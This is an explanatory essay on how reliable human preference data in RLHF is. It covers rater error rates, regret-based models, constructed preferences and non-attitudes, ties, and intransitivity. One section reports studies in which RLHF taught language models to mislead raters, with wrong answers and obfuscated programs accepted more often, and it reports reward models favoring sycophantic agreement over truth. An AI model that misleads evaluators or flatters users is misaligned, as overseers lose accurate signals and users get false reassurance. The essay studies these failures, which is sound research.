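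| Hidden instruction to the model | Crowdworkers found an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Write authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the authoritative responses, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. If every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught about 57 percent of the errors in cautious responses, 21 percent in ordinary ones and 9 percent in authoritative ones. These figures are rough, because some marks were probably false alarms and the researchers knew what they were testing. The researchers also note that the cautious responses tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. Still, the 30 percent in the worked example seems high compared with the figures for ordinary and authoritative text.

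A separate group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the responses, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the text seemed. Hosking and colleagues say they cannot tell which causes which, but they found that people have trouble judging one property at a time. When they showed crowdworkers a response written for a different prompt, the crowdworkers marked it down for factual errors as well as for irrelevance, although the change of prompt had not made its facts any worse.

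Raters also reward responses that agree with the user, and researchers call such agreement sycophancy. Suppose the man with the bad back adds that his brother takes ibuprofen with warfarin and has always been fine. A response that accepts this as reassuring will be more pleasant to read than one that contradicts him. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an analysis in which matching the user's beliefs was among the features that best predicted human preferences. In the same work, a model fitted to preferences favored sycophantic responses over truthful ones. Unlike length, agreement could mislead even a rater who reads every word, because she may share the user's mistake.

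### How often raters miss errors

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people missed errors on two tasks with known answers. In the first, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model picked one of two possible answers and argued for it. In the second, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

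Before RLHF, the raters accepted between 41 and 47 percent of the wrong answers about passages and 30 percent of the wrong programs. RLHF, which favors whatever raters approve of, raised these figures to between 65 and 70 percent for the passages and 48 percent for the programs. A rater who tossed a coin would accept only half of the wrong answers. The raters had not become lazier, since they still used the full three minutes on the passages after tuning and spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs.

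The programming task shows how a careful rater can still miss a bug. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. Wrong programs from the tuned model often passed every test a rater wrote. These programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied even more on their tests.

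The raters' verdicts on programs correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the results of the full set of tests, which averaged 34 per problem. A developer who checked only whether raters agreed would have overestimated their accuracy.

These were judgments of single outputs under short time limits, and comparing two responses could make some errors easier to catch. If one answer says ibuprofen is safe with warfarin and the other says it is dangerous, the rater knows one is wrong. But she may not know which, and two responses from the same model may contain the same mistake.

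Longer answers should be harder to judge, but there is little evidence on this. *DeepRepoQA* (2026), which tests systems that answer questions about large collections of code, compared the scores given by a panel of people and a panel of language models. The correlation between the two was 0.98 for answers under 100 words and 0.92 for answers over 300 words. Agreement fell slightly with length, but agreement does not measure accuracy, since both panels could miss the same mistake.

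*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that experts judging long research answers agreed much more when the comparison included only a strong, a middling and a weak system than when the systems were close in quality. In RLHF the two responses often come from the same model, so many pairs will be close in quality.

### What people compare when they judge behavior

Clips of an agent's behavior usually end before the task does, so a rater comparing two of them has to decide what to judge. She could judge only what happens in the clips, or also consider where the agent is at the end of each clip and whether it could have done better.

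The most common assumption in RLHF is that she judges partial return, the total reward the agent collects during the clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for two clips, the model is

P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = σ(R₁ − R₂)

The alternative is regret, which measures how much worse the agent's decisions were than the best available ones. Write V*(s) for the most reward an agent could expect to collect from situation s onward, and Q*(s, a) for the most it could expect after first taking action a. Then

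regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

summed over the steps of the clip, and the chance of choosing clip 1 is σ(regret₂ − regret₁).

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, use a delivery game in which each move costs 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. Suppose a car starts five moves from the goal. In clip A it drives two moves away and picks up a coin, and in clip B it drives two moves closer.

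| | Reward in the clip | Best total still available afterward | Sum | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A: away from the goal, with a coin | −1 | 43 | 42 | 3 |
| Clip B: toward the goal | −2 | 47 | 45 | 0 |

The partial-return model predicts that 73 percent of raters will prefer clip A, while the regret model predicts that 95 percent will prefer clip B. If raters judge by regret and the developer assumes partial return, the fitted model will represent driving away from the goal as something people like. Earlier work by Knox and colleagues found that regret fitted human choices better in a game like this one, where actions have predictable effects.

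When chance is involved, good decisions can also turn out badly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery in which winning is better than losing, but buying the ticket was a poor decision either way. They distinguish regret from a third model, in which the rater considers both the reward in the clip and the prospects at the end of it. Someone who buys a winning ticket does well under this model but still has nonzero regret.

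Partial return and regret predict the same preferences between two responses to the same prompt if each response is treated as a single action with nothing after it. A response's regret is then the best achievable reward for that prompt minus the response's own reward. The best achievable reward is the same for both responses, so it cancels when they are compared.

The distinction between partial return and regret also applies to longer conversations. Suppose the chatbot first asks the man whether he has ever had a stomach ulcer. The question gives him no advice, so its partial return is low, but it may be the best response available, in which case its regret is low too. A rater would need to know a good deal about medicine to judge the regret, because it depends on what a better response would have achieved.

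### What raters believe about the system

Regret as defined above assumes that the agent will act perfectly after the clip ends, but raters may expect it to make mistakes. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) uses the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and worse for a clumsy one. A rater who overestimates the car's skill may therefore teach it to take the cliff road, where it will eventually fall off. The paper's model replaces perfect future behavior in the regret formula with the behavior that the rater expects from the agent.

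They tested whether such beliefs affect real choices by showing people pairs of simulated driving videos, one faster and one more cautious. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. After exclusions, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the third. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, so it provides little evidence about less certain choices.

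Raters with more accurate beliefs about how an agent plays do not always produce better training data. Dandekar and colleagues simulated raters judging an agent that made some of its moves at random. When half of the moves were random, raters who knew this produced a better agent (average return −7.4) than raters who assumed perfect play (−8.5). When a tenth were random, raters who wrongly assumed perfect play produced the better agent (3.1, compared with 1.5).

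When comparing text, a rater might hold a similar belief about what happens after the response. If she expects the chatbot to correct itself when the man asks a follow-up question, she may tolerate a brief answer that she would otherwise consider dangerous.

### Changing the raters to fit the model

A developer who assumes that raters compare clips by partial return can look for a model that describes raters better, or try to make raters behave as the current one assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the second approach with the delivery game. They first showed each clip with either its partial return or its regret, with about 40 people in each group. They did not tell anyone to use the number, but people's choices moved toward the model that matched the number they saw. This is much like giving raters a performance table, and it was possible only because the researchers had written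 the game's rewards.

Next, they taught one group of ten people to calculate partial return and another ten to calculate regret. Each group's choices then fitted the matching model better than an untrained group's did. When the researchers trained new groups on the delivery game and tested them on a different one, the partial-return training carried over but the regret training did not, possibly because it was tiring. Even so, untrained people's choices in the second game fitted the regret model better than trained people's choices fitted the partial-return model.

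The easiest change was to reword the question. The researchers asked one group which path had "better immediate outcomes" and another which path reflected "better decision-making", instead of asking which path they preferred. With nine people per group, only the first wording had a significant effect on choices, and that effect was small.

Better conformity usually led to better learned rewards. But although people trained on partial return followed that model closely, the rewards fitted to their choices in the original game worked comparatively poorly. The method also has a more basic limit for long text, because a rater who has been taught which question to answer about medical advice still needs medical knowledge to answer it.

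### Experts, checking and hindsight

Hiring raters who already have that knowledge may not solve the problem, because a model they prefer can still give many unsafe answers. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analyzed 26,804 comparisons of medical responses by more than 736 clinicians, who did not know which model had written which response. The clinicians also rated responses for accuracy and harmlessness from −2 to +2, with negative ratings for misleading or unsafe content. GPT-OSS 120B, which ranked first on preferences, received negative ratings for harmlessness 18.0 percent of the time, compared with 5.0 percent for DeepSeek-Chat, which ranked third. The models did not all answer the same mix of questions, so these figures do not show that one is safer than the other.

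Ignorance cannot fully explain this result. The clinicians gave the negative ratings themselves, so in some comparisons they evidently recognized a problem and still chose the response that had it. Elhassan and colleagues found that length, clarity and completeness together predicted choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness. They call the first three surface features, which seems harsh for completeness, since an answer that omits a warning can hurt someone. The data do not include errors that the clinicians missed, so expertise may help with detection more or less than these figures suggest.

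Another option is to give raters a way to check facts, but they have to use it well. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and the crowdworkers still found only about a fifth as many errors in ordinary responses as the researchers did. Checking one statement at a time should be easier, but raters can still disagree. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, people with full internet access disagreed about whether the pharaoh Ramesses III had brought Egypt stability, since he had defended the country against its enemies but its economy was under strain.

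A language model could also give the rater a critique of each response. In the worked example, a critique that raised the share of raters who notice the false claim from 30 to 60 percent would reverse the result, leaving the polished answer 0.41 below the correct one. False alarms about the correct answer would undo some of this gain. In 2024, Wen and colleagues suggested critiques and debates between models as possible aids but did not test them. They noted that few studies had tried such aids on subtle, misleading errors.

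The most direct way to restore the older assumption is for raters to wait for the consequences before judging. For code, this can take seconds. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether their outputs were actually correct, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled raters far less often. But for an essay, there may be no later event that settles how good it was.

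The consequences of medical advice are slow to appear and depend partly on luck. Suppose 5 percent of patients who follow the bad advice about ibuprofen have a serious bleed, compared with 1 percent of those who follow the good advice. If a rater compares one patient from each group, neither will have a serious bleed in 94 percent of pairs, and she will learn nothing from those pairs about which advice was better. In nearly 6 percent of pairs only one patient will bleed, and in about a sixth of those it will be the patient who followed the good advice.

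## Whether there is a stable preference to measure

A rater may understand two responses and still not have decided which she likes better. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a fixed score for her, so it assumes that she already has a preference and that her choice reflects it with some error. But people often answer readily when they have no settled view, and small changes in the question can then change their answer.

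### Three accounts of an answer

Suppose the rater who preferred the long answer about warfarin sees the same pair a month later and picks the short warning. Perhaps she still preferred the long answer but made a mistake because she was tired. Thurstone's law and the reward model both assume that her judgments vary in this way, with random errors around a fixed value. If they do, the average will get closer to that value as she makes more judgments.

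Or she may have had no view about such advice until someone asked, and built one each time from whatever came to mind. Perhaps she noticed the sympathetic opening the first time, and had just read an instruction about safety the second time. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) trace this idea to the psychologists John Payne and Paul Slovic, who argued in the 1990s that people construct many preferences during questioning. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90 percent survival rate than when told that it has a 10 percent mortality rate. A constructed preference still reflects something the rater cares about, but it may not predict what she would say if the question were worded differently.

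She may also have had no preference on either occasion, and clicked because the form required it. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers on some political issues correlated only weakly with their earlier answers to the same questions. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues report that survey results change dramatically when people can say "I don't know", and that non-attitudes do not predict what people do or what they think about related issues. Rating forms in RLHF may offer a tie at most, which does not distinguish raters who find two responses equally good from raters who have no opinion.

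Comparing two texts is more concrete than answering a question about foreign policy, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They expect preferences to be less stable when raters judge political neutrality, emotional support or harm.

### Two bets in two orders

The best-known evidence for constructed preferences comes from gambling experiments. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) used pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, for an expected value of $3.95. The long shot offered a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2, for an expected value of $3.94.

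The psychologists asked 173 students which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, the students saw each bet by itself and named the lowest price they would accept for a ticket to play it. That price should leave a student indifferent between selling and playing. A student who would rather play the safe bet should therefore ask more for it than for the other bet.

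Most students did the opposite. They chose the safe bet in 51 percent of the pairs, and in 83 percent of those they then put a higher price on the long shot. When they had chosen the long shot, they put a higher price on the safe bet only 6 percent of the time. Carelessness doesn't explain this difference, since it should produce mistakes in both directions. The students weren't indifferent either, since they reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them.

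Lichtenstein and Slovic think a student who names a price starts from the amount he could win, here $16, and adjusts it downward for the odds and the possible loss. Choosing between bets has no such starting point. In a second experiment, with 49 pairs, the relative size of the possible losses affected only choices, and the relative size of the winnings affected only prices. Reversals were less common in this experiment, which asked for the most a student would pay to play a bet instead of the least he would accept for it.

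They also tried to remove the effect with real money and careful instructions. Fourteen students made each judgment three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last one. The students still made the predicted reversal in 32 percent of pairs and the opposite one in 5 percent. One student interviewed by Lichtenstein and Slovic had chosen the safe bet all three times, but had priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. When asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices. A year later, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reported an extended replication in Las Vegas.

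These results break an assumption called procedure invariance, which says that equivalent ways of asking give the same order. According to Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992), this requires that prices reflect preferences and that the same mental process produce both prices and choices. A reversal shows that at least one of these conditions fails. It does not prove that the student in the interview had no preference, because he might have had a stable preference for the safe bet and been bad at naming prices. But someone who saw only his prices would have got his preference wrong and could not have detected the error from the prices alone.

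### How analysts handle conflicting answers

Decision analysts guard against this problem by asking for the same preference in more than one way. Suppose the family looking for a flat says a quiet street is worth at most $50 a month in extra rent. Later they choose a quiet flat over a noisy one that costs $120 a month less and is otherwise identical. The analyst shows them both answers. They may decide that $50 was a careless guess, or that they chose the quiet flat because they had visited the noisy one during rush hour. The analyst then uses the answer they still accept in the model.

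An analyst who assumes an ideally rational decision-maker treats one of the two answers as a mistake. The constructive approach in MCDA instead assumes, according to Hüllermeier and Słowiński, that people's preferences about the options "do not pre-exist in their minds", and that the analyst and the decision-maker build them together. Neither $50 nor $120 has to be the true figure, because the family is still working out how much quiet matters to them.

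This approach is hard to test. Hüllermeier and Słowiński say that both the decision-maker and the model learn during the process, and that nobody can measure the decision-maker's progress. An analyst therefore cannot easily show that the family ended up with better preferences than another set of questions would have given them. The family's main safeguard is that they can reject the recommendation.

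A single answer can sometimes reveal a conflict, for example if the family ranks one flat above another that is better on every criterion. If the family does not correct such an answer, the analyst can use rough sets, a method that separates the conclusions supported by all of the answers from those supported by only some.

A rater who judges a pair only once has no chance to cross-check or revise her answer. Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used RLHF data sets rarely include two judgments of the same output by the same person, so a developer usually cannot tell whether a rater would repeat her answer.

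### Rating one response or choosing between two

Rating a response by itself is the nearest equivalent in RLHF to pricing a bet. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared ratings with choices on 500 pairs of short responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated single responses from 1 to 7, and another thirteen chose between the two responses in a pair or called them equal. The order implied by the ratings differed from the choices on 59 percent of pairs.

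Most of the disagreements involved a tie, so they are less serious than they sound. Ratings and choices favored opposite responses in only 14 percent of pairs. In another 45 percent, one method gave a tie and the other gave a winner. When both methods gave a winner, they agreed about two thirds of the time.

Different people did the rating and the choosing, so the study does not show that any one person's preference reversed. Even when four workers faced the same choice, the fourth matched the majority of the other three only 63 percent of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. Ordinary disagreement between people could therefore explain much of the gap between ratings and choices.

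The form of the question seemed to affect which reward model performed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both collected from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. Human judges then compared the picks with responses from a third model. When the judges made choices, the choice-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points over the original model, and the ratings-trained one raised it by 5.3 points. When the judges gave ratings, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively. The difference between those two gains is too small to mean much, but the clear advantage of training on choices had disappeared, which a developer who used choices for both training and testing would not have discovered.

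### The same rater and similar text

Bansal and colleagues could not say how often one person contradicts herself. Ghafouri and colleagues later looked for such contradictions in two data sets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (2026), people in the United States scored how harmful English-language prompts were.

The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (19.9 percent), and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 were (35.7 percent).

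Both figures need careful interpretation. In an appendix, the researchers apply the same similarity threshold to a much larger pool of PRISM pairs and find that 55 percent are inconsistent, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs they include. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by 90 to 100 people. The researchers say that four of the seven pairs differ in ways that should affect the score. One pair, for instance, consists of a question about how a school records grades and a question about what personal details it keeps. The classification in the appendix implies that in about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the rater gave the worse prompt a higher score, as the researchers thought appropriate.

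The three pairs with equivalent prompts are better evidence. For these, 16.7 percent of the judgments differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, one rater gave 100 to one request for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a constructed preference that depends on the wording. But the two requests use different technical terms, and a rater who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor might not realize that they ask for the same thing. That rater could have a stable view about sabotage and still give those scores.

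PRISM also allows a stricter test, because some people scored exactly the same response to the same prompt more than once. The researchers found 44 such cases with scores at least 15 points apart and sorted them by suspected cause.

| Classification | Cases | Example, with one person's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
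| Measurement artifact, such as inattention | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply that agreed with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

The researchers selected these cases because the scores conflicted, so the 57 percent is a share of the conflicts they found and does not measure how common non-attitudes are among all judgments. The labels also depend partly on the researchers' opinion of the content. For example, they counted conflicting scores for a greeting as a non-attitude if they could not imagine a reason to care about the greeting. They cite the strong link between type of content and type of failure as support for their categories, but their sorting method largely created that link. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

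The 25 non-attitudes all involved factual questions or small talk such as greetings and thanks. None involved opinions or contested values. All four conflicts over writing and other tasks went into the constructed category. In one, a person had asked for a story about chicken and dumplings, received advice on planning a cookbook, and scored it 100 once and 50 another time. Four cases are very few, but they suggest that raters of essays and code are more likely to waver between standards than to have no opinion.

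Even if these scores really are unstable, comparisons might not be. A rater in a generous mood might give one essay 87 and another 80, and in a stricter mood give them 54 and 47. Both scores would drop by 33 points, but she would still prefer the first essay.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also asked whether inconsistent raters affect the majority verdict. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation they would expect from grouping the same person's scores at random. A low ratio means the person gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme.

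The half of raters with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, with 50 points as the cutoff. They report that removing the raters with high ratios changed the majority label for 18.6 percent of prompts. They conclude that inconsistent raters tend to take a more permissive view of harm, so their inconsistency is not neutral noise.

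The ratio does not measure whether a person repeats her own judgments, though. A rater who gives every privacy prompt 90 gets a low ratio, while one who carefully separates mild from serious invasions of privacy may get a high one. Removing the second rater could make the remaining scores look more consistent but less accurate. Some labels also change whichever half of the raters the researchers keep. The appendix reports 17 changed labels with only the low-ratio raters and 11 with only the high-ratio raters. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered data, and they say whether filtering would improve one is still an open question.

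### Different meanings of "helpful"

A rater can be consistent and still answer a different question from the one the developer had in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. For the man taking warfarin, the second rater will choose the long answer with the sympathetic opening, and the third will choose the short warning. Each might make the same choice every time, so repeating the question would not reveal that they interpret "helpful" differently.

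Psychologists say measurement invariance fails when the same question measures different things in different people. A developer can detect this by interviewing raters about how they understand the instructions. A developer can also use differential item functioning analysis to find questions that people from different groups answer differently even though they otherwise seem to hold the same attitude.

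The remedy depends on why the raters disagree. If two raters understand "helpful" the same way but value different things, the developer might want a model that adapts to each kind of user. If they understand the word differently, clearer instructions may remove the disagreement. For medical advice, the developer could ask raters to judge separately whether a response is accurate, complete and clearly written.

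### Whether a noise model is enough

A defender of the usual method can reply that a reward model does not require raters to have fixed preferences. If a rater chooses the short warning in 75 percent of situations, a random utility model represents this as a modest preference for the warning, whatever made her change her answer. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, but they object that the model cannot distinguish a modest preference from a non-attitude, or from answers that depend on wording or the order of the responses.

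Three groups of raters can each choose a short warning over a long answer 75 percent of the time for different reasons. In the first group, everyone has the same modest preference for the warning, with random noise. In the second, choice depends only on the instructions. Three quarters of the raters read a version that emphasizes safety and choose the warning, while the rest read a version that emphasizes kindness and choose the long answer. In the third, half of the raters always choose the warning, and the other half have no preference and pick at random. The Bradley-Terry model fits a score gap of 1.10 to all three groups. If each rater answered again under the same instructions, the share who repeated their first answer would differ between the groups.

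| Source of the 75 percent | Same answer with the same instructions | Same answer with the other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| A modest preference with noise | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| The wording of the instructions | 100% | 0% |
| Half firm preferences, half non-attitudes | 75% | 75% |

Changing the instructions reveals which group's answers depend on them. But repeating each comparison only once makes the group with non-attitudes look more reliable than the group in which everyone has a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues expect a person with a genuine preference to give the same answer nearly every time, and they treat agreement near 50 percent as a sign of non-attitudes. A rater who finds two good essays equally good would also agree with herself about half the time. To distinguish indifference from non-attitudes, a developer would need several repeats from each rater and some pairs in which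 one response is clearly better.

The damage from non-attitudes depends on how people without a preference choose. Suppose half of the raters have a view, and 90 percent of them choose the short warning. If the other half pick at random, the warning wins 70 percent of comparisons, and its score lead over the long answer shrinks from 2.20 to 0.85. If the other half always pick the longer answer, the warning wins only 45 percent and gets the lower score.

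More elaborate noise models could include a term for each rater's reliability or for the order of the responses. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge such models but argue that different failures need different remedies. For example, a developer should discard non-attitudes but improve the question when the answer depends on the wording. Their argument is persuasive, although a more elaborate model could help identify which remedy a data set needs. Both approaches require repeated or reworded questions, which ordinary comparison data do not contain.

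Repeating some comparisons need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing raters 5 to 8 percent of their items again, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a budget of $5,000. The repeats would give a developer a rough version of the analyst's cross-check. To let raters revise their answers, as the family could, the developer would also have to show them their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by.

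## Whether preferences form one consistent ordering

A rater could give the same answer every time she sees a pair and still have preferences that no score can represent. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, and if 5 exceeds 3 and 3 exceeds 2, then 5 exceeds 2. Representing preferences by a numerical score therefore assumes that every pair of options is comparable and that preferences are transitive, as Hüllermeier and Słowiński point out.

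Completeness means that for any two responses, the rater prefers one of them or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, note that these two assumptions guarantee a score that ranks a finite set of options in her order of preference. The Bradley-Terry model also has to reproduce how often raters choose each response. Luce derived the model from the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the assumption that the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on what else is on offer.

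### When a rater cannot rank two answers

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her father died of a heart attack two days after she told him his chest pain was probably indigestion. She asks whether a doctor could have saved him. The chatbot could answer candidly that early treatment often saves people with his symptoms, and explain why so many families make the same mistake. Or it could console her by saying that she acted out of love and could not have known, without mentioning the odds of survival with treatment.

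A rater who cannot choose between these answers might be indifferent, meaning she finds them equally good. She might not know whether the medical claim is true or which answer would help a grieving person. Or she might know both and still find the answers incomparable, because she values honesty and comfort and has no way to weigh one against the other.

A small improvement to one answer can help distinguish these cases. If the developer fixes a clumsy sentence in the candid answer, an indifferent rater should now prefer it. A rater who finds the answers incomparable, or who doesn't know enough to compare them, will probably still be unable to choose. In the second case, a cardiologist or a grief counselor could tell her which is better.

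When a form forces a choice, all three raters pick an answer, so the data look complete even if the raters' preferences are incomplete. Suppose raters split evenly when comparing the consoling answer with either the original candid answer or the improved one, but 90 percent prefer the improved version to the original. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best Bradley-Terry fit places the consoling answer between the two candid ones. It predicts that 64 percent of raters will prefer the improved version to the consoling answer and that 64 percent will prefer the consoling answer to the original, although raters split evenly on both comparisons in the data.

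Some forms allow ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) uses two older extensions of the Bradley-Terry model, one by Rao and Kupper and one by Davidson. In the Rao-Kupper version, a response has to win by a margin α before the rater prefers it. If d is A's score minus B's,

P(A wins) = σ(d − α) and P(B wins) = σ(−d − α)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With α = ln 2, two responses with equal scores each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. If A leads by 1.10, it wins 60 percent of the time, loses 14 percent and ties 26 percent.

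This model makes ties most likely when the scores are equal, which fits people who are indifferent but not people who can't judge the answers or find them incomparable. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined votes from sites where users compare answers from two AI models and can declare a draw. The question's difficulty and subjectivity predicted draws better than the closeness of the models' ratings. Leaving draws out of the rating updates also made predictions 1 to 3 percent more accurate in relative terms, even though the tests still included draws. These ratings describe whole models, and a weak model can match a strong one on an easy question, so some draws may still reflect two equally good answers. But a developer who treats every tie as a sign of equal quality will probably be wrong about many of them. Separate buttons for "equally good", "I can't tell" and "better in different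 ways" would let users show which they meant.

### Methods that allow incomparability

Outranking methods, a branch of multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) that began with Bernard Roy's ELECTRE in the 1960s, allow two options to be incomparable. In ELECTRE, option A outranks option B if enough of the criteria, by weight, support the claim that A is at least as good as B, and A is not too much worse than B on any criterion. The analyst sets the weight of each criterion and the total weight that counts as enough support. The analyst may also set a veto threshold, which is a shortfall on one criterion so large that no advantage on the others can make up for it.

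Suppose an analyst gives honesty and comfort weights of 0.4 each and clarity a weight of 0.2, and one answer needs support of at least 0.6 to outrank the other. The two answers to the grieving woman are equally clear, so the candid answer has the support of honesty and clarity, and the consoling answer has the support of comfort and clarity. Each therefore has support of 0.6. If the differences in honesty and comfort are small, each answer outranks the other and the two are classed as indifferent. If both differences are large enough to trigger a veto, neither outranks the other and they are incomparable. A weighted sum could give the two answers equal totals in both situations.

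The drawback of ELECTRE is a less definite result. It may leave a family with two flats that it cannot rank, and the family can visit both again. Similarly, a developer could treat both answers to the grieving woman as acceptable, or train the chatbot to ask what she wants to know. But the tuning objective described earlier requires a number for every response, so it cannot represent two responses as incomparable. ELECTRE also depends on named criteria, weights and thresholds, none of which a rater supplies when she clicks on a response.

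### Weak and strong transitivity

Raters do not always repeat their choices, so a test of transitivity has to use probabilities. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) defines three forms of stochastic transitivity, which all apply when A beats B and B beats C, each at least half of the time.

| Assumption | How often A must beat C | If A beats B 60% and B beats C 80% of the time |
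|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least half of the time | At least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least as often as in the closer of the other two pairs | At least 60% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least as often as in the more one-sided of the other two pairs | At least 80% |
| Bradley-Terry model | The odds multiply | 86% |

A ranking requires at least weak stochastic transitivity. The strong form holds in any model where the chance of winning rises with the difference between two scores, whatever the shape of the curve. If choices violate the strong form, replacing the logistic curve with Thurstone's normal curve will not make the model fit them.

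The warfarin example with the flawed copy violates the strong form. Raters narrowly preferred the short warning to the long answer, and preferred the long answer to its flawed copy 95 percent of the time, so they should have preferred the short warning to the flawed copy at least 95 percent of the time. They did so only 60 percent of the time, although the three answers still have a clear order. The answers to the grieving woman violate even the weak form. The original candid answer tied with the consoling one, which tied with the improved candid one, so the original should have at least tied with the improved version, but it lost 90 percent of the time.

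### How one person's preferences can form a cycle

A cycle occurs when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *REBEL* (2024) names two well-known causes. Pooling the preferences of people who disagree can produce a cycle even if each person is consistent, and one person can produce a cycle by judging different pairs on different features.

Amos Tversky showed in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) that a person's preferences can form a cycle. He used five gambles, from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Each step raised the chance of winning by 1 in 24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents. He displayed the chances as shaded parts of a disk, so neighboring gambles looked almost equally likely to win, and people tended to choose the larger prize. When they compared the first and last gambles, the difference in chances was obvious, and they tended to choose the better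 chance. Most of the eight students in the main experiment showed this pattern, but Tversky had picked them from a group of 18 after a preliminary session, so the result is little evidence of how common such cycles are.

The same thing could happen with medical advice. Suppose answers A, B and C mention five, six and seven important precautions, and A is the warmest and C the coldest. A rater doesn't notice when one precaution is missing, so she chooses the warmer answer, preferring A to B and B to C. When she compares A with C, she notices that A is missing two precautions, considers this more important than warmth, and prefers C.

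*ELSPR* (2025) describes similar cycles in language models that judge text. It also describes cycles that can occur even when the judge notices every difference. A judge that chooses whichever response is better on two out of three qualities can produce this second kind.

| | Rigor | Vividness | Richness of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Response B | Middle | Worst | Best |
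| Response C | Worst | Best | Middle |

Suppose A beats B on rigor and vividness, B beats C on rigor and detail, and C beats A on vividness and detail. A judge who picks whichever option wins on more qualities will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This cycle arises because the rule ignores how large the differences are. A judge who gave each quality points and added them up would also consider several qualities, but would never produce a cycle.

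### Cycles, noise and changes of mind

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober replied to Tversky by re-examining his data and those of more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They argued that many of the data sets were consistent with transitive preferences. Part of their argument concerns sampling error. A rater with no preference among three items who judges each pair once will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Even a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with probabilities of 75, 75 and 90 percent, will produce one 11 percent of the time.

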